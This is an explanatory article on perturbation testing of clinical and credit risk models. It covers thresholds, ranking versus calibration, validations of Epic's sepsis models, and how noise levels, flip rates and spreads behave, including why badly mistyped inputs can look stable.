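# Testing risk predictions by adding noise to their inputs

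## Risk models, unfamiliar inputs and late outcomes

A risk model takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or a borrower's payment history, and returns the probability that a stated outcome will happen. Hospitals use risk models to find patients who may be getting worse, family doctors use them to decide who should take preventive medicine, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. People usually act on these predictions well before anyone can know whether they were right. A perturbation test is one way to check a prediction in the meantime. The tester makes many copies of the input, changes each one slightly, usually with random noise, and runs them all through the same model. If the predicted risk hardly changes, the tester considers the prediction stable. If it varies widely or crosses the threshold for action, the tester treats the prediction with suspicion.

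### From a risk to a decision

A predicted risk describes a group of similar people. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a five-year risk of death of 0.3. Among 100 people with the same recorded characteristics, a doctor should expect 30 to die within five years, but can't tell from the prediction which people will die.

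Doctors use a threshold to decide whether a predicted risk calls for treatment. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends a calculator called QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. QRISK3 estimates the chance that a person will develop it within ten years. If lifestyle changes have not worked or are unsuitable, doctors should offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to anyone whose risk is 10% or more. They usually don't offer one to a patient at 9.9%, though NICE tells them not to rule it out if the patient wants one or the score may underestimate the risk. The threshold is a policy choice. It was 20% until 2014, as Geddes noted in *In full* (2016), a letter from NHS England to family doctors, so a patient with a steady risk of 15% went from below the threshold to above it that year without any change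 in health.

Lenders work in much the same way. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850, with higher scores for safer borrowers. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's manual whose text dates from 2007, the scores rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Each bank sets its own cut-off based on how much risk it will accept. Some banks use two different scores with a cut-off for each, which leaves a grey area of applicants who pass one and fail the other. A FICO score is not a probability, so to turn a score of, say, 660 into a default rate, a bank needs records of how borrowers with that score have repaid. If it gets the rate wrong, its loans can be far riskier than it intended.

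### Ranking and calibration

A model ranks well if cases with the outcome tend to get higher scores than cases without it. It is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten cases with a predicted risk of 0.1 should have the outcome.

Researchers usually report how well a model ranks cases as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (one where the outcome happened) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

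The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients very well and still return wrong risks. If every prediction from a perfectly calibrated heart-risk model were halved, the patients' order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor using the 10% threshold would miss everyone whose real risk lies between 10% and 20%. Conversely, a model that returned the population average for everyone would be well calibrated overall, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would not help a doctor choose whom to treat.

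Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested an opioid risk score from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, in three health systems. The score ranked patients well, at 0.815, but it was poorly calibrated, with risks that were too low for the patients who went on to have the outcomes. Some products do not return a probability. Epic's current model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, gives a score from 0 to 100, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

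### Why a good average says little about one person

AUROC and calibration both measure a model's performance across a group of people. A single patient either has a heart attack within ten years or does not, and either result is compatible with a predicted risk of 0.2. Evaluators therefore have to pool people, and errors in opposite directions can then cancel out. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* compares this to a blood pressure monitor whose errors depend on the time of day. The monitor's average reading may be acceptable even though its reading at any given hour is wrong.

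Such an average can hide large differences in individual patients' predictions. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* studied heart-disease prediction in English primary care by rebuilding a risk model under different modelling choices, such as which variables to include, how to handle missing data and whether to allow for the long-run trend in heart disease. Individual patients' risks changed considerably, but the usual performance measures did not detect this. Extrapolated to all of England, the results imply that the choice of model could wrongly put 3.8 million patients above the threshold for statin treatment. The long-run trend accounted for most of that figure.

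In other cases, a model fails mainly on a few people. GRACE is a widely used score for the risk of death within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Collin Stultz of MIT and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a second model trained on the same data, and treated disagreement between the two as a sign of unreliability. MIT News reported in *Technique reveals whether models of patient risk are accurate* that, for the 1% of patients with the most disagreement, GRACE separated those who died from those who survived no better than chance. These patients tended to be older and to have more cardiac risk factors. They were too few to lower the AUROC of the whole group much.

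A model's AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 for the current Epic sepsis model over 198,494 hospital encounters, about two thirds of which were emergency visits where the patient was well enough to leave afterward. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. It is easy to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle, and including many such pairs probably raises the AUROC.

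A small error in predicted risk can change the decision for someone close to a threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a patient who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if the risk were 0.05 or more. The fitted equation estimated the risk at 0.051. When they allowed for uncertainty in the equation's coefficients, the mean estimate was 0.047, so the patient would not choose a biopsy.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

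Developers fit a risk model to past cases. An input is unfamiliar if it is unlike those cases, whether because the case is rare, a recorded value is wrong, or the population has changed. A prediction is unreliable if the predicted risk is far from the true frequency of the outcome among similar cases or, for a model that only assigns classes, if the class is wrong. Unfamiliar inputs often have unreliable predictions, but not always, and familiar inputs can have them too.

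Riley and colleagues explain that estimates are more uncertain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics because the development data contained few people like them. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) simulated this problem with intensive care records. They removed every patient with a particular diagnosis from the training data, trained a model to predict death in hospital, and applied it to the patients they had left out. A hospital would face the same situation if it began admitting people with a disease it had never treated.

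Meijerink and colleagues also simulated mistyped or wrongly scaled values by multiplying one randomly chosen measurement by 10 or by 1,000, as a faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing mistake might do. Errors in real records may be harder to notice. In April 2016 TPP, which makes the SystmOne records system, discovered that its software had been mapping medical codes wrongly when it filled in QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. Scores going back to 2009 may have been inaccurate. The MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, concluded that some scores may have been too high and others too low, and that the overall risk to patients was low. According to Geddes, the corrected scores typically differed fairly little from the old ones, and the main clinical danger was to patients whose corrected score fell on the other side of the treatment threshold.

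A wrong value in a credit file can be hard to spot because the file may still look ordinary. The FDIC explains that if a bank fails to report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model might use the customer's highest past balance instead. The customer then seems to be using much more of the available credit, and the score falls. The file now looks like those of the many customers who really do borrow close to their limits.

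A change in protocol or population can expose a model to a mix of cases that its developers did not have, even if each record is accurate and each patient unremarkable. This may happen when a hospital starts sending a certain type of surgical patient to intensive care instead of another ward. Moving a model to a different hospital has the same effect. The University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

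### The record of Epic's hospital models

Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to health systems across its customer base. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, collected the outside validations that journals published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies from 34 sites, with more than 2.3 million patients. The first-generation sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also performed below the company's figures, and none of the five models with more than one study had a mean AUROC above 0.79.

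The mean AUROC is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. Within a single group of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.72. Differences between patient populations are one likely cause. Patel and colleagues also mention overfitting to the original hospitals and drift over time, and pooled AUROCs cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most of the studies reported no calibration figures, so the size of the errors in the predicted risks is largely unknown.

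In response to the analysis, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients, had undergone a separate, independent validation in four health systems (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

That validation supports the company's claim about how well the model ranks patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 encounters and measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, higher than the old model's at every site. All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records. Even so, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, and only 13% to 26% of the patients who reached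 it had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

Measured performance also depends on whether the model is judged by hospital stay or hour by hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the current model without local tuning. Its AUROC was 0.86 using the peak score from each stay, but 0.62 when scores were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in their tuned versions, to between 0.75 and 0.86 with a four-hour window. A doctor looking at an alert has only the score from that moment, so the lower figures are closer to what the doctor faces.

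### Waiting for the outcome

All of these validations depended on knowing which patients had developed sepsis. Outcome delay, the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known, is short for sepsis. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median warning came about 2 to 10 hours before onset. Yet Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the earliest of the three sepsis studies that Patel and colleagues pooled dates from 2021. Besides waiting for outcomes, researchers have to gather enough cases, settle on a definition of sepsis and do the analysis.

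Most outcomes take longer. A readmission model typically predicts 30 days ahead, and GRACE predicts six months ahead. In banking, the Basel standards that the BIS publishes use a one-year probability of default for loans to companies, governments and banks, and FICO scores cover two years. Default itself takes time to establish, because the legal definition in *Capital Requirements* requires a material debt to be more than 90 days overdue, unless the lender concludes sooner that full repayment is unlikely. QRISK3 has the longest wait of these examples, at ten years, so the outcomes for a score from December 2026 will not be fully known until December 2036. Heart attacks in the first year or two give some early evidence, but only about the people who have them soonest.

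The QRISK2 error, for example, went unnoticed for about seven years. When TPP found it, even the oldest affected scores had not reached the end of their ten-year period, so a practice that waited for complete outcomes before checking its predictions could not yet have checked any of the affected scores.

Some predictions cannot be reliably checked against outcomes, because people acted on them and changed what happened. A patient who takes a statin because of a high risk score may avoid a heart attack, which makes the score look like a false alarm. A bank that rejects an applicant does not find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

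Doctors and lenders who have to act before outcomes are known need checks that don't rely on them. Some of these checks monitor a stream of inputs and scores for signs of change. A perturbation test can start from a single case, as soon as the model has scored it.

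## How a perturbation test is run

Measurement science has a standard version of the perturbation test. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), a guide from an international committee on measurement standards, describes it for results that a laboratory calculates from several slightly uncertain readings. The analyst draws random values for the readings, repeats the calculation with each set, and looks at how widely the results vary. A perturbation test follows the same steps with a risk model in place of the calculation. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) suggests this method for carrying the uncertainty of laboratory results through a machine-learning model.

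A risk model's formula may be wrong, whereas a laboratory usually has good reason to trust its own. Adding noise to the model's inputs does not check its formula against real outcomes.

### The steps

For a single case, the tester does the following:

1. Choose which features to change.
2. Set the size and shape of the noise for each of them.
3. Make K copies of the case, each with freshly drawn noise.
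4. Run the original and all the copies through the model, including any processing that real cases go through first.
5. Summarise how far the predicted risk moved.
6. Compare that figure with a cut-off set on past cases.
7. If the figure is above the cut-off, flag the case and do whatever the hospital or bank has decided to do with flagged cases.

The tester has to be able to run the model but does not need access to its internals. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Models to Improve Early Detection*, a study of a grapevine disease, generated random copies of the input because this procedure works with any model that outputs a confidence score. Some models, including large language models, can give different answers to the same input. With these, the tester should also run the unchanged input several times to measure how much the output varies without added noise.

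### One patient worked through

Suppose a risk model uses a single laboratory value, z, on a standardised scale where 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The model calculates the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a risk p:

log-odds = −3 + 0.9z

A patient with z = 1 has log-odds of −2.1, which is a risk of 0.109. Doctors treat at 10% or more, so this patient qualifies. The tester now adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to z. Five copies might look like this:

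| Copy | Noise added to z | Predicted risk | Treat at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.109 | yes |
| 1 | +0.21 | 0.129 | yes |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.083 | no |
| 3 | +0.05 | 0.114 | yes |
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.099 | no |
| 5 | +0.40 | 0.149 | yes |

Let p₀ be the original risk, p₁ to p_K the risks of the copies, and p̄ the copies' average. The usual summaries are:

spread = √[ ((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²) / (K − 1) ]

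flip rate = (number of copies on the other side of the threshold from p₀) / K

largest change = the biggest of |p₁ − p₀|, …, |p_K − p₀|

For these five copies, the spread is 0.026, the flip rate is 40% and the largest change is 0.040. With a very large number of copies, the flip rate settles at about 36%. This is how often noise of this size lowers z by more than 0.108, which takes it below 0.892 and the risk below 10%. The spread depends on the size of the noise and on how steep the model is at this patient, and comes to about 0.026, or 0.027 if the calculation allows for the curve in the model.

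The patient's spread is small, at less than three percentage points, but the flip rate is high, at 36%, because the patient's risk starts so close to the 10% threshold. A patient with z = 2 has a risk of 0.231 and a spread of 0.048, nearly twice as large, yet only about one copy in 9,000 falls below 10%. If the threshold were 20%, the flip rates would be about 0.4% for the first patient and 25% for the second, but the spreads would be the same.

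The flip rate is more useful when a fixed threshold decides the treatment, and the spread is more useful when the doctor and patient discuss the risk itself. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained models instead of changing their inputs, and also found that a patient's predicted risk could vary without changing the yes-or-no decision.

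The spread measures distance from the copies' average, so it would be zero if every copy jumped from 0.10 to 0.20. The tester can catch this by also reporting p̄ − p₀. A small difference is normal because, as JCGM notes, a curved model's average result differs from its result at the original inputs. For the patient with z = 1, the copies average 0.112. The largest change reveals a rare jump, but it grows with the number of copies. For this patient it is typically about 0.05 with 10 copies and 0.12 with 1,000, so testers can compare it between cases only if K is the same.

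Some studies use slightly different measures. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested image classifiers and reported label stability, which is one minus the flip rate. They also reported the average absolute change in the probability of the top class, whichever class that was. The second measure can miss a flip. If noise moves the risk from 0.45 to 0.55, the top class has a probability of 0.55 both times, so the measured change is zero.

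### Choosing the size of the noise

One option is to match the noise to measurement error, so that the copies resemble results the laboratory might have reported if it had repeated the test. Ebbert, Bastien and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of uncertainty in the classification of multivariate assays*, did this for PAM50, a test that assigns breast tumours to subtypes from the activity of 50 genes. They measured each of four typical samples 12 times. In one sample, for example, one gene's readings had a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.085, so they drew the copies' values for that gene from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

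Repeated measurements also showed that genes with low activity had noisier readings. Ebbert and colleagues therefore set the noise for each gene according to its reading and the tumour's subtype when they tested 847 tumours from a clinical trial. They also repeated the test with the lowest and highest plausible noise. In the HER2-enriched subtype, 92% of copies kept their original class with the low estimate and 88% with the high one.

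If nobody has repeated the measurements, as is often the case, the tester can scale the noise to each feature's standard deviation in the training data. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, did this to test how well a language model predicted labels from tables of data. They set the variance of the noise to a fraction α of each feature's variance and raised α in steps. They expressed α as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, with α = 10^(−ratio/10). At 20 decibels, the noise has a standard deviation one tenth of the feature's, and at 10 decibels, about a third. Lange, Adaçay and colleagues (2026), in *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson's disease*, added noise with a standard deviation of up to half the feature's.

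Scaling the noise to each feature's standard deviation is convenient, but that standard deviation mostly reflects real differences between people. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, noise of 0.3 standard deviations typically changes a patient's age by several years, although hospitals almost always know how old their patients are. A model that relies heavily on age would then look unstable for no practical reason. The same setting might add too little noise to a blood test that varies a lot from day to day.

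The choice of noise level can affect the flip rate as much as the model does. If the noise for the patient with z = 1 were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the flip rate would be 14% instead of 36%. A flip rate means little without its noise level, and readers also need to know why the tester chose that level. JCGM advises analysts to record the reason for the distribution they assign to each input. Laboratories can help by passing on the measurement method, the units and any known imprecision with each result, as Li and Plebani recommend.

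The noise does not have to be normal. JCGM recommends a normal distribution when the analyst knows only a best estimate and its uncertainty, and a uniform one when the analyst knows only the upper and lower limits. A uniform distribution would suit an age recorded in whole years, since the patient could be anywhere between one birthday and the next.

### One feature or several

Changing one feature at a time shows which features the prediction is sensitive to, and so which measurements would be worth repeating, but can miss cases where two small errors together change the decision. Changing all the features at once is closer to a real record, where every measurement has some error, but it does not show which feature caused a change in the prediction.

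If several features change together, the tester has to decide whether their noise should be correlated. For two features with noise of sizes s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, the tester draws two independent standard normal numbers, u₁ and u₂, and adds:

noise in feature 1 = s₁u₁

noise in feature 2 = s₂(ρu₁ + √(1 − ρ²) u₂)

Setting ρ to zero makes the noise independent. JCGM gives the general method for any number of features, which uses their full covariance matrix.

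Whether the noise should be independent or correlated across inputs depends on what it represents. Two blood values may rise and fall together across patients even though the laboratory's errors in measuring them are unrelated. Ebbert and colleagues assumed independent errors for this reason, but centred the noisy copies on the sample's real readings so that related genes stayed high or low together. Correlated noise makes more sense if the copies should instead resemble other patients similar to this one. A damaged blood sample fits neither case, because it can distort several results at once in a pattern that does not match the normal correlations between patients.

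Khomiakov and Frellsen tried both kinds of noise and found little difference in average accuracy. But averages over datasets can't show whether the choice matters for a particular patient. If two features both raise the risk, noise that increases both will move the prediction further than noise that often increases one and decreases the other.

Before trusting a stable result, the tester should check that the noise changed the model's input. Kalita and Singh applied six changes to their images, including a two-degree rotation. In a set of very small retinal scans, the rotation left every image unchanged, so the model's answer could not change. The same could happen with a patient record if the software rounds values after the tester adds noise.

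The size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect on the model. In the same study, compressing small photographs altered them about half as much as brightening them, but compression flipped 22% of predictions and brightening flipped 3%.

### Categories, missing values and derived features

Adding 0.07 to a yes-or-no field for diabetes produces a value that no patient has. Khomiakov and Frellsen left categories unchanged and used only datasets in which more than half the features were numeric, which removed 32 of 222 classification datasets. A hospital can't exclude patients whose records are mostly diagnosis codes, but it could switch each category with a small probability, ideally the known rate at which staff enter that code wrongly. If it leaves categories unchanged, a low spread is no evidence that the prediction would change little after a coding mistake.

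Khomiakov and Frellsen also dropped rows with missing values, which a tester can't do for a patient who needs a prediction today. If the model accepts missing values, the tester can leave the gap in every copy. Many systems fill the gap first, often with the population average. Adding ordinary measurement noise to the filled-in value then makes the prediction look far too certain, because nobody measured that value in the patient. It is better to draw a new plausible value for each copy from patients who are similar in other respects.

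Normally distributed noise can push a value past a physical limit, for example by making a concentration negative. The simplest remedy is to move any such value to the limit, as Kalita and Singh did with pixel brightness, but if this happens often, many copies end up at the limit and their average shifts. Adding the noise to the logarithm of a positive value instead keeps the value positive and makes the noise proportional to it.

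When a feature is calculated from other features, the tester should change the original measurements and recalculate it. Body mass index comes from height and weight, so a copy with a new weight needs a new index. JCGM likewise advises rewriting related inputs, where possible, in terms of the independent quantities behind them. *From landmark uncertainty to clinical confidence*, a study of screening for hip dysplasia, applied the same approach to medical images. It drew 10,000 sets of possible positions for the anatomical landmarks on each scan, calculated the hip angle from each set, and plotted the angles as a histogram.

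### Why impossible copies mislead

Adding noise to each input independently can produce impossible combinations, even when each value is possible on its own. For example, it can push a patient's diastolic blood pressure above the systolic. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in methods that explain a model by shuffling or replacing its inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises checking for dependence between inputs before using such methods.

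The model has no training data near an impossible copy, so its prediction there mostly reflects how that type of model extrapolates, as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains. A decision tree returns a constant value beyond its last split, while a logistic regression continues along the same slope. The same impossible copy could make one model look stable and the other unstable, without showing how either behaves on real patients. Small noise produces fewer impossible copies, but can still produce them for patients near the edge of the data.

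One remedy is to convert each value to its rank in the training data, place the ranks on a normal scale, make the change there and convert back. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* uses this approach and reports much less extrapolation. The drawback for a perturbation test is that a value above everything in the training data has no proper rank, and software that assigns it the highest rank will convert it back to the highest training value. The copies would then look more ordinary than the original, and a mistyped value could disappear from the test.

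Another remedy is to train a second model to generate only realistic copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that somebody then has to verify that model too. Verification will be hardest for rare patients, since the second model's training data also includes few people like them.

### Measuring a whole group

A tester can also add noise to every case in a group and compare the distribution of predicted risks before and after. This difference is the batch shift. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, describe a common measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To use it here, the tester sorts the predictions into bands of risk. If P is the share of original predictions in a band and Q is the share of noisy ones, then:

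batch shift = sum over all bands of P × ln(P / Q)

The result is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. It becomes infinite if the noise moves every case out of a band, so the bands should not be too narrow.

Suppose that, of 100 patients, 20 have a risk below 5%, 60 have a risk between 5% and 15%, and 20 have a risk above 15%. If noise moves ten patients from the middle band to the bottom one and ten to the top one, by equal amounts, the movements cancel and the average risk stays the same. But the bands now hold 30, 40 and 30 patients. The batch shift is 0.081, so it detects a change that doesn't appear in the average.

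Suppose that ten patients in the bottom band change places with ten in the top band. The shares are still 20, 60 and 20, so the batch shift is zero, yet 20 patients have crossed the 10% threshold. Batch shift misses this because it compares only the shares in each band, not individual patients' predictions. To find out how many decisions would change, a tester has to calculate a flip rate for each patient and average the rates.

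Some batch shift is also expected from a good model, because adding noise makes the inputs, and usually the predictions, more varied. The useful comparison is with the batch shift that the same noise caused in an earlier group of cases.

### How many copies

A flip rate from a small number of copies is a rough estimate. If the true flip rate is f, the standard error of an estimate from K copies is √[f(1 − f) / K]. The table shows this error for the patient with z = 1, whose true flip rate is 36%, along with the typical error in the spread.

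| Copies (K) | Range containing about 95% of estimated flip rates | Typical error in the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% to 66% | 24% |
| 50 | 23% to 49% | 10% |
| 100 | 27% to 45% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 33% to 39% | 2% |

Ten copies are enough to show that this patient's prediction is not completely stable, but not to tell a flip rate of 20% from one of 50%. When K is small, seeing no flips is also weak evidence of stability. After ten copies without a flip, the true flip rate could still be as high as 26%. Ebbert and colleagues chose K to get the precision they wanted. If about 2% of 100,000 copies of a sample changed class, the estimated flip rate would be accurate to within 0.09 percentage points.

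The test requires K extra predictions for each case. This hardly matters for a simple formula, and JCGM reported in 2008 that a personal computer could do a million evaluations in a few seconds. Large models can slow down considerably. Kalita and Singh used only six copies per image, so each image needed seven predictions instead of one, but the measured slowdown was between 7.9 and 15.2 times. Making the copies presumably accounts for some of the slowdown beyond sevenfold.

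When each prediction is slow, JCGM suggests using 50 or 100 copies and assuming that the results follow a normal distribution. The tester can then estimate the flip rate from their average and spread. For the patient with z = 1, this would give about 33% instead of 36%, because the risks of the copies are not quite symmetrical. The tester can also save time by starting with a few copies and adding more only until the figures are stable, so that most of the effort goes to patients close to the cut-off.

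### Setting the cut-off and handling flagged cases

The tester can set a cut-off without knowing any outcomes. Kalita and Singh ranked the movements of past images to set a limit that a new image would rarely exceed, and the same reasoning works for the spread. To flag no more than about 5% of ordinary cases, the tester measures the spread for each of n past cases, sorts the spreads from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 1,000 past cases, this is the 951st. A new case from the same population then has at most a 5% chance of a larger spread.

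This controls how many cases the hospital has to review, but it does not show that the flagged predictions are wrong more often than the others. To check that, the tester needs past cases with known outcomes, which for a ten-year risk are at least ten years old. The 5% figure also stops being reliable if the population changes.

The right response to a flagged case depends on the likely cause. If one blood test is responsible, repeating it is often best. Averaging two independent readings reduces the noise for the patient with z = 1 from 0.3 to about 0.21. If a value looks odd, someone can check it against the original record, and a lender can ask the applicant for documents. Ebbert and colleagues proposed giving doctors the uncertainty information in a usable form. A doctor who knows that a patient's risk is 10.9% and that a repeat test could easily put it below 10% can treat the decision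 as close and give more weight to what the patient wants.

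## What theory says about stable and unstable predictions

Simple calculus shows when the spread of predictions under noise adds information beyond the original prediction, and why a badly wrong input can produce the smallest spread.

### The small-noise approximation

Let p(x) be the predicted risk for a patient with features x₁ to x_d, and let e₁ to e_d be the noise in one copy. Let g_j be the slope of the model in feature j, meaning the change in predicted risk per unit increase in that feature. If the noise is small, the model is close to a straight line over the range of the copies:

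p(x + e) ≈ p(x) + g₁e₁ + … + g_d e_d

The original risk p(x) is the same for every copy, so all the variation comes from the noise terms. If g is the column of slopes (the gradient) and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, then:

variance of the predicted risk ≈ gᵀΣg

The spread is the square root of this variance. If the noise is independent across features, with sizes s₁ to s_d, the variance is g₁²s₁² + … + g_d²s_d². A correlation of ρ between two features' noise adds 2ρ(g₁s₁)(g₂s₂). Suppose typical noise in one blood test moves the risk by 0.015 and in another by 0.012, and a higher value of either test raises the risk. The spread is 0.019 if the errors are independent, 0.023 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.014 if it is −0.5.

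Laboratories use the same approximation. *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* (Wang and Iyer, 2005) explains that the international guide to measurement uncertainty recommends a first-order expansion like this one, and a second-order expansion when that is inadequate.

In logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d. When the log-odds rise slightly, the risk rises p(1 − p) times as much, so the slope in feature j is p(1 − p)b_j. Putting this into the variance formula gives:

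spread ≈ p(1 − p) × √(bᵀΣb)

The square root is the standard deviation of the log-odds caused by the input noise. In the worked example it is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. For the patient with z = 1, the formula gives 0.109 × 0.891 × 0.27 = 0.026, which agrees with the spread of the predicted risks for the noisy copies.

### When the spread only repeats the predicted risk

If the tester uses the same noise for everyone, √(bᵀΣb) is also the same for everyone, and the spread depends only on p. Two patients with a predicted risk of 0.109 therefore get the same spread, even if one is a typical patient and the other has a combination of illnesses that never appeared in the training data.

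This is not an artefact of the approximation. In logistic regression, each copy's log-odds are the original log-odds plus a draw from one fixed distribution, so the original risk determines the whole distribution of the copies. It also determines the flip rate. For normally distributed noise and a threshold t:

flip rate = Φ(−|log-odds of p − log-odds of t| / √(bᵀΣb))

Here Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below v. The patient with z = 1 is 0.097 from the 10% threshold on the log-odds scale, and Φ(−0.097 / 0.27) is 36%.

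Spread therefore ranks patients by how close their predicted risk is to 0.5, and flip rate ranks them by how close it is to the threshold. Anyone can produce both rankings from the predicted risks, without making any copies. The test can still help a doctor by translating a laboratory's imprecision into a range of risks, but with this kind of model and noise, it can't identify the patients for whom the model is wrong.

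When each patient has their own noise level, two patients with the same predicted risk can have different spreads. Suppose one patient's value comes from the laboratory, with noise of 0.3, and another's comes from a less precise bedside device, with noise of 0.5. Both have a predicted risk of 0.109, but their spreads are 0.026 and 0.044. The extra information is how staff took each measurement, and the tester has to supply it.

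Non-linear models also break the link, because their slopes differ between patients. For any model whose risks lie strictly between 0 and 1:

spread ≈ p(1 − p) × √(hᵀΣh)

where h is the column of slopes of the log-odds at that particular patient. A tester can divide the spread by p(1 − p) to remove the part that the predicted risk already supplies. If two patients both have a risk of 0.109 but the log-odds have a slope of 0.9 at one and 2.0 at the other, noise of 0.3 gives spreads of 0.026 and 0.058.

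A steep slope can be correct, however. The risk of a dangerous heart rhythm climbs quickly once potassium is far enough from normal, so a model that has learned this correctly will be unstable for those patients. Ignoring potassium altogether would make a model perfectly stable when potassium changes.

### Why noise raises the average risk

The straight-line approximation implies that the copies average out to the original risk. They usually don't, because the model curves. JCGM gives the correction in a draft amendment to its guide from July 2025. For independent, normally distributed noise:

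average of the copies − original risk ≈ ½ × (sum over features of second derivative × noise variance)

The second derivative measures how quickly the slope itself changes. For logistic regression, with s = √(bᵀΣb), the correction is:

shift in the mean ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)s²

The shift is positive when p is below 0.5, negative when p is above 0.5, and zero at 0.5. For the patient with z = 1, it is 0.0028, which accounts for the copies' average of 0.112. The shift is positive here because the curve gets steeper as the risk rises towards 0.5, so adding 0.3 to this patient's z raises the risk by 0.029, while subtracting 0.3 lowers it by only 0.024.

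In most medical and lending applications, nearly everyone has a risk below 0.5, so noise raises the average prediction for the whole group. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution in a population of 10,000 patients and the model from the worked example is exactly right. The model predicts an average risk of 6.50%, and about 650 patients have the outcome. After the tester adds noise of 0.3 to every z, the average prediction rises to 6.67%, or 667 patients. The noise doesn't change the patients' actual risks, so about 650 still have the outcome.

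The average predicted risk would also rise if a hospital replaced its analyser with a less precise one, even if the new machine were right on average and the patients were no sicker. Someone who saw only the predictions could easily mistake this rise for a change in the population.

### A mistyped value

Suppose the patient's true value is z = 1, but someone enters the laboratory result in the wrong unit and the model receives z = 12. The log-odds are −3 + 0.9 × 12 = 7.8, which gives a risk of 0.9996. The spread is 0.9996 × 0.0004 × 0.27, or about 0.0001, so the prediction from the wrong value looks more than 200 times as stable as the prediction from the true one.

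The table shows what happens between these two values, using the small-noise formula for the spread.

| Recorded z | Predicted risk | Spread | Flip rate at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.109 | 0.026 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.048 | 0.01% |
| 3.3 | 0.49 | 0.067 | almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.917 | 0.021 | almost 0 |
| 12 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |

A moderate error increases the spread because it moves the patient to a steeper part of the curve. A large error moves the patient past the steep part and onto the flat part, so the prediction from any value above about 5.7 looks steadier than the prediction from the correct one. The flip rate is even worse at detecting errors, since an error of one unit is enough to make flips rare.

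Errors in the other direction may be more dangerous. At z = −12 the predicted risk is about one in a million and the spread is even smaller, so the patient would miss out on treatment because of a prediction that looks completely stable.

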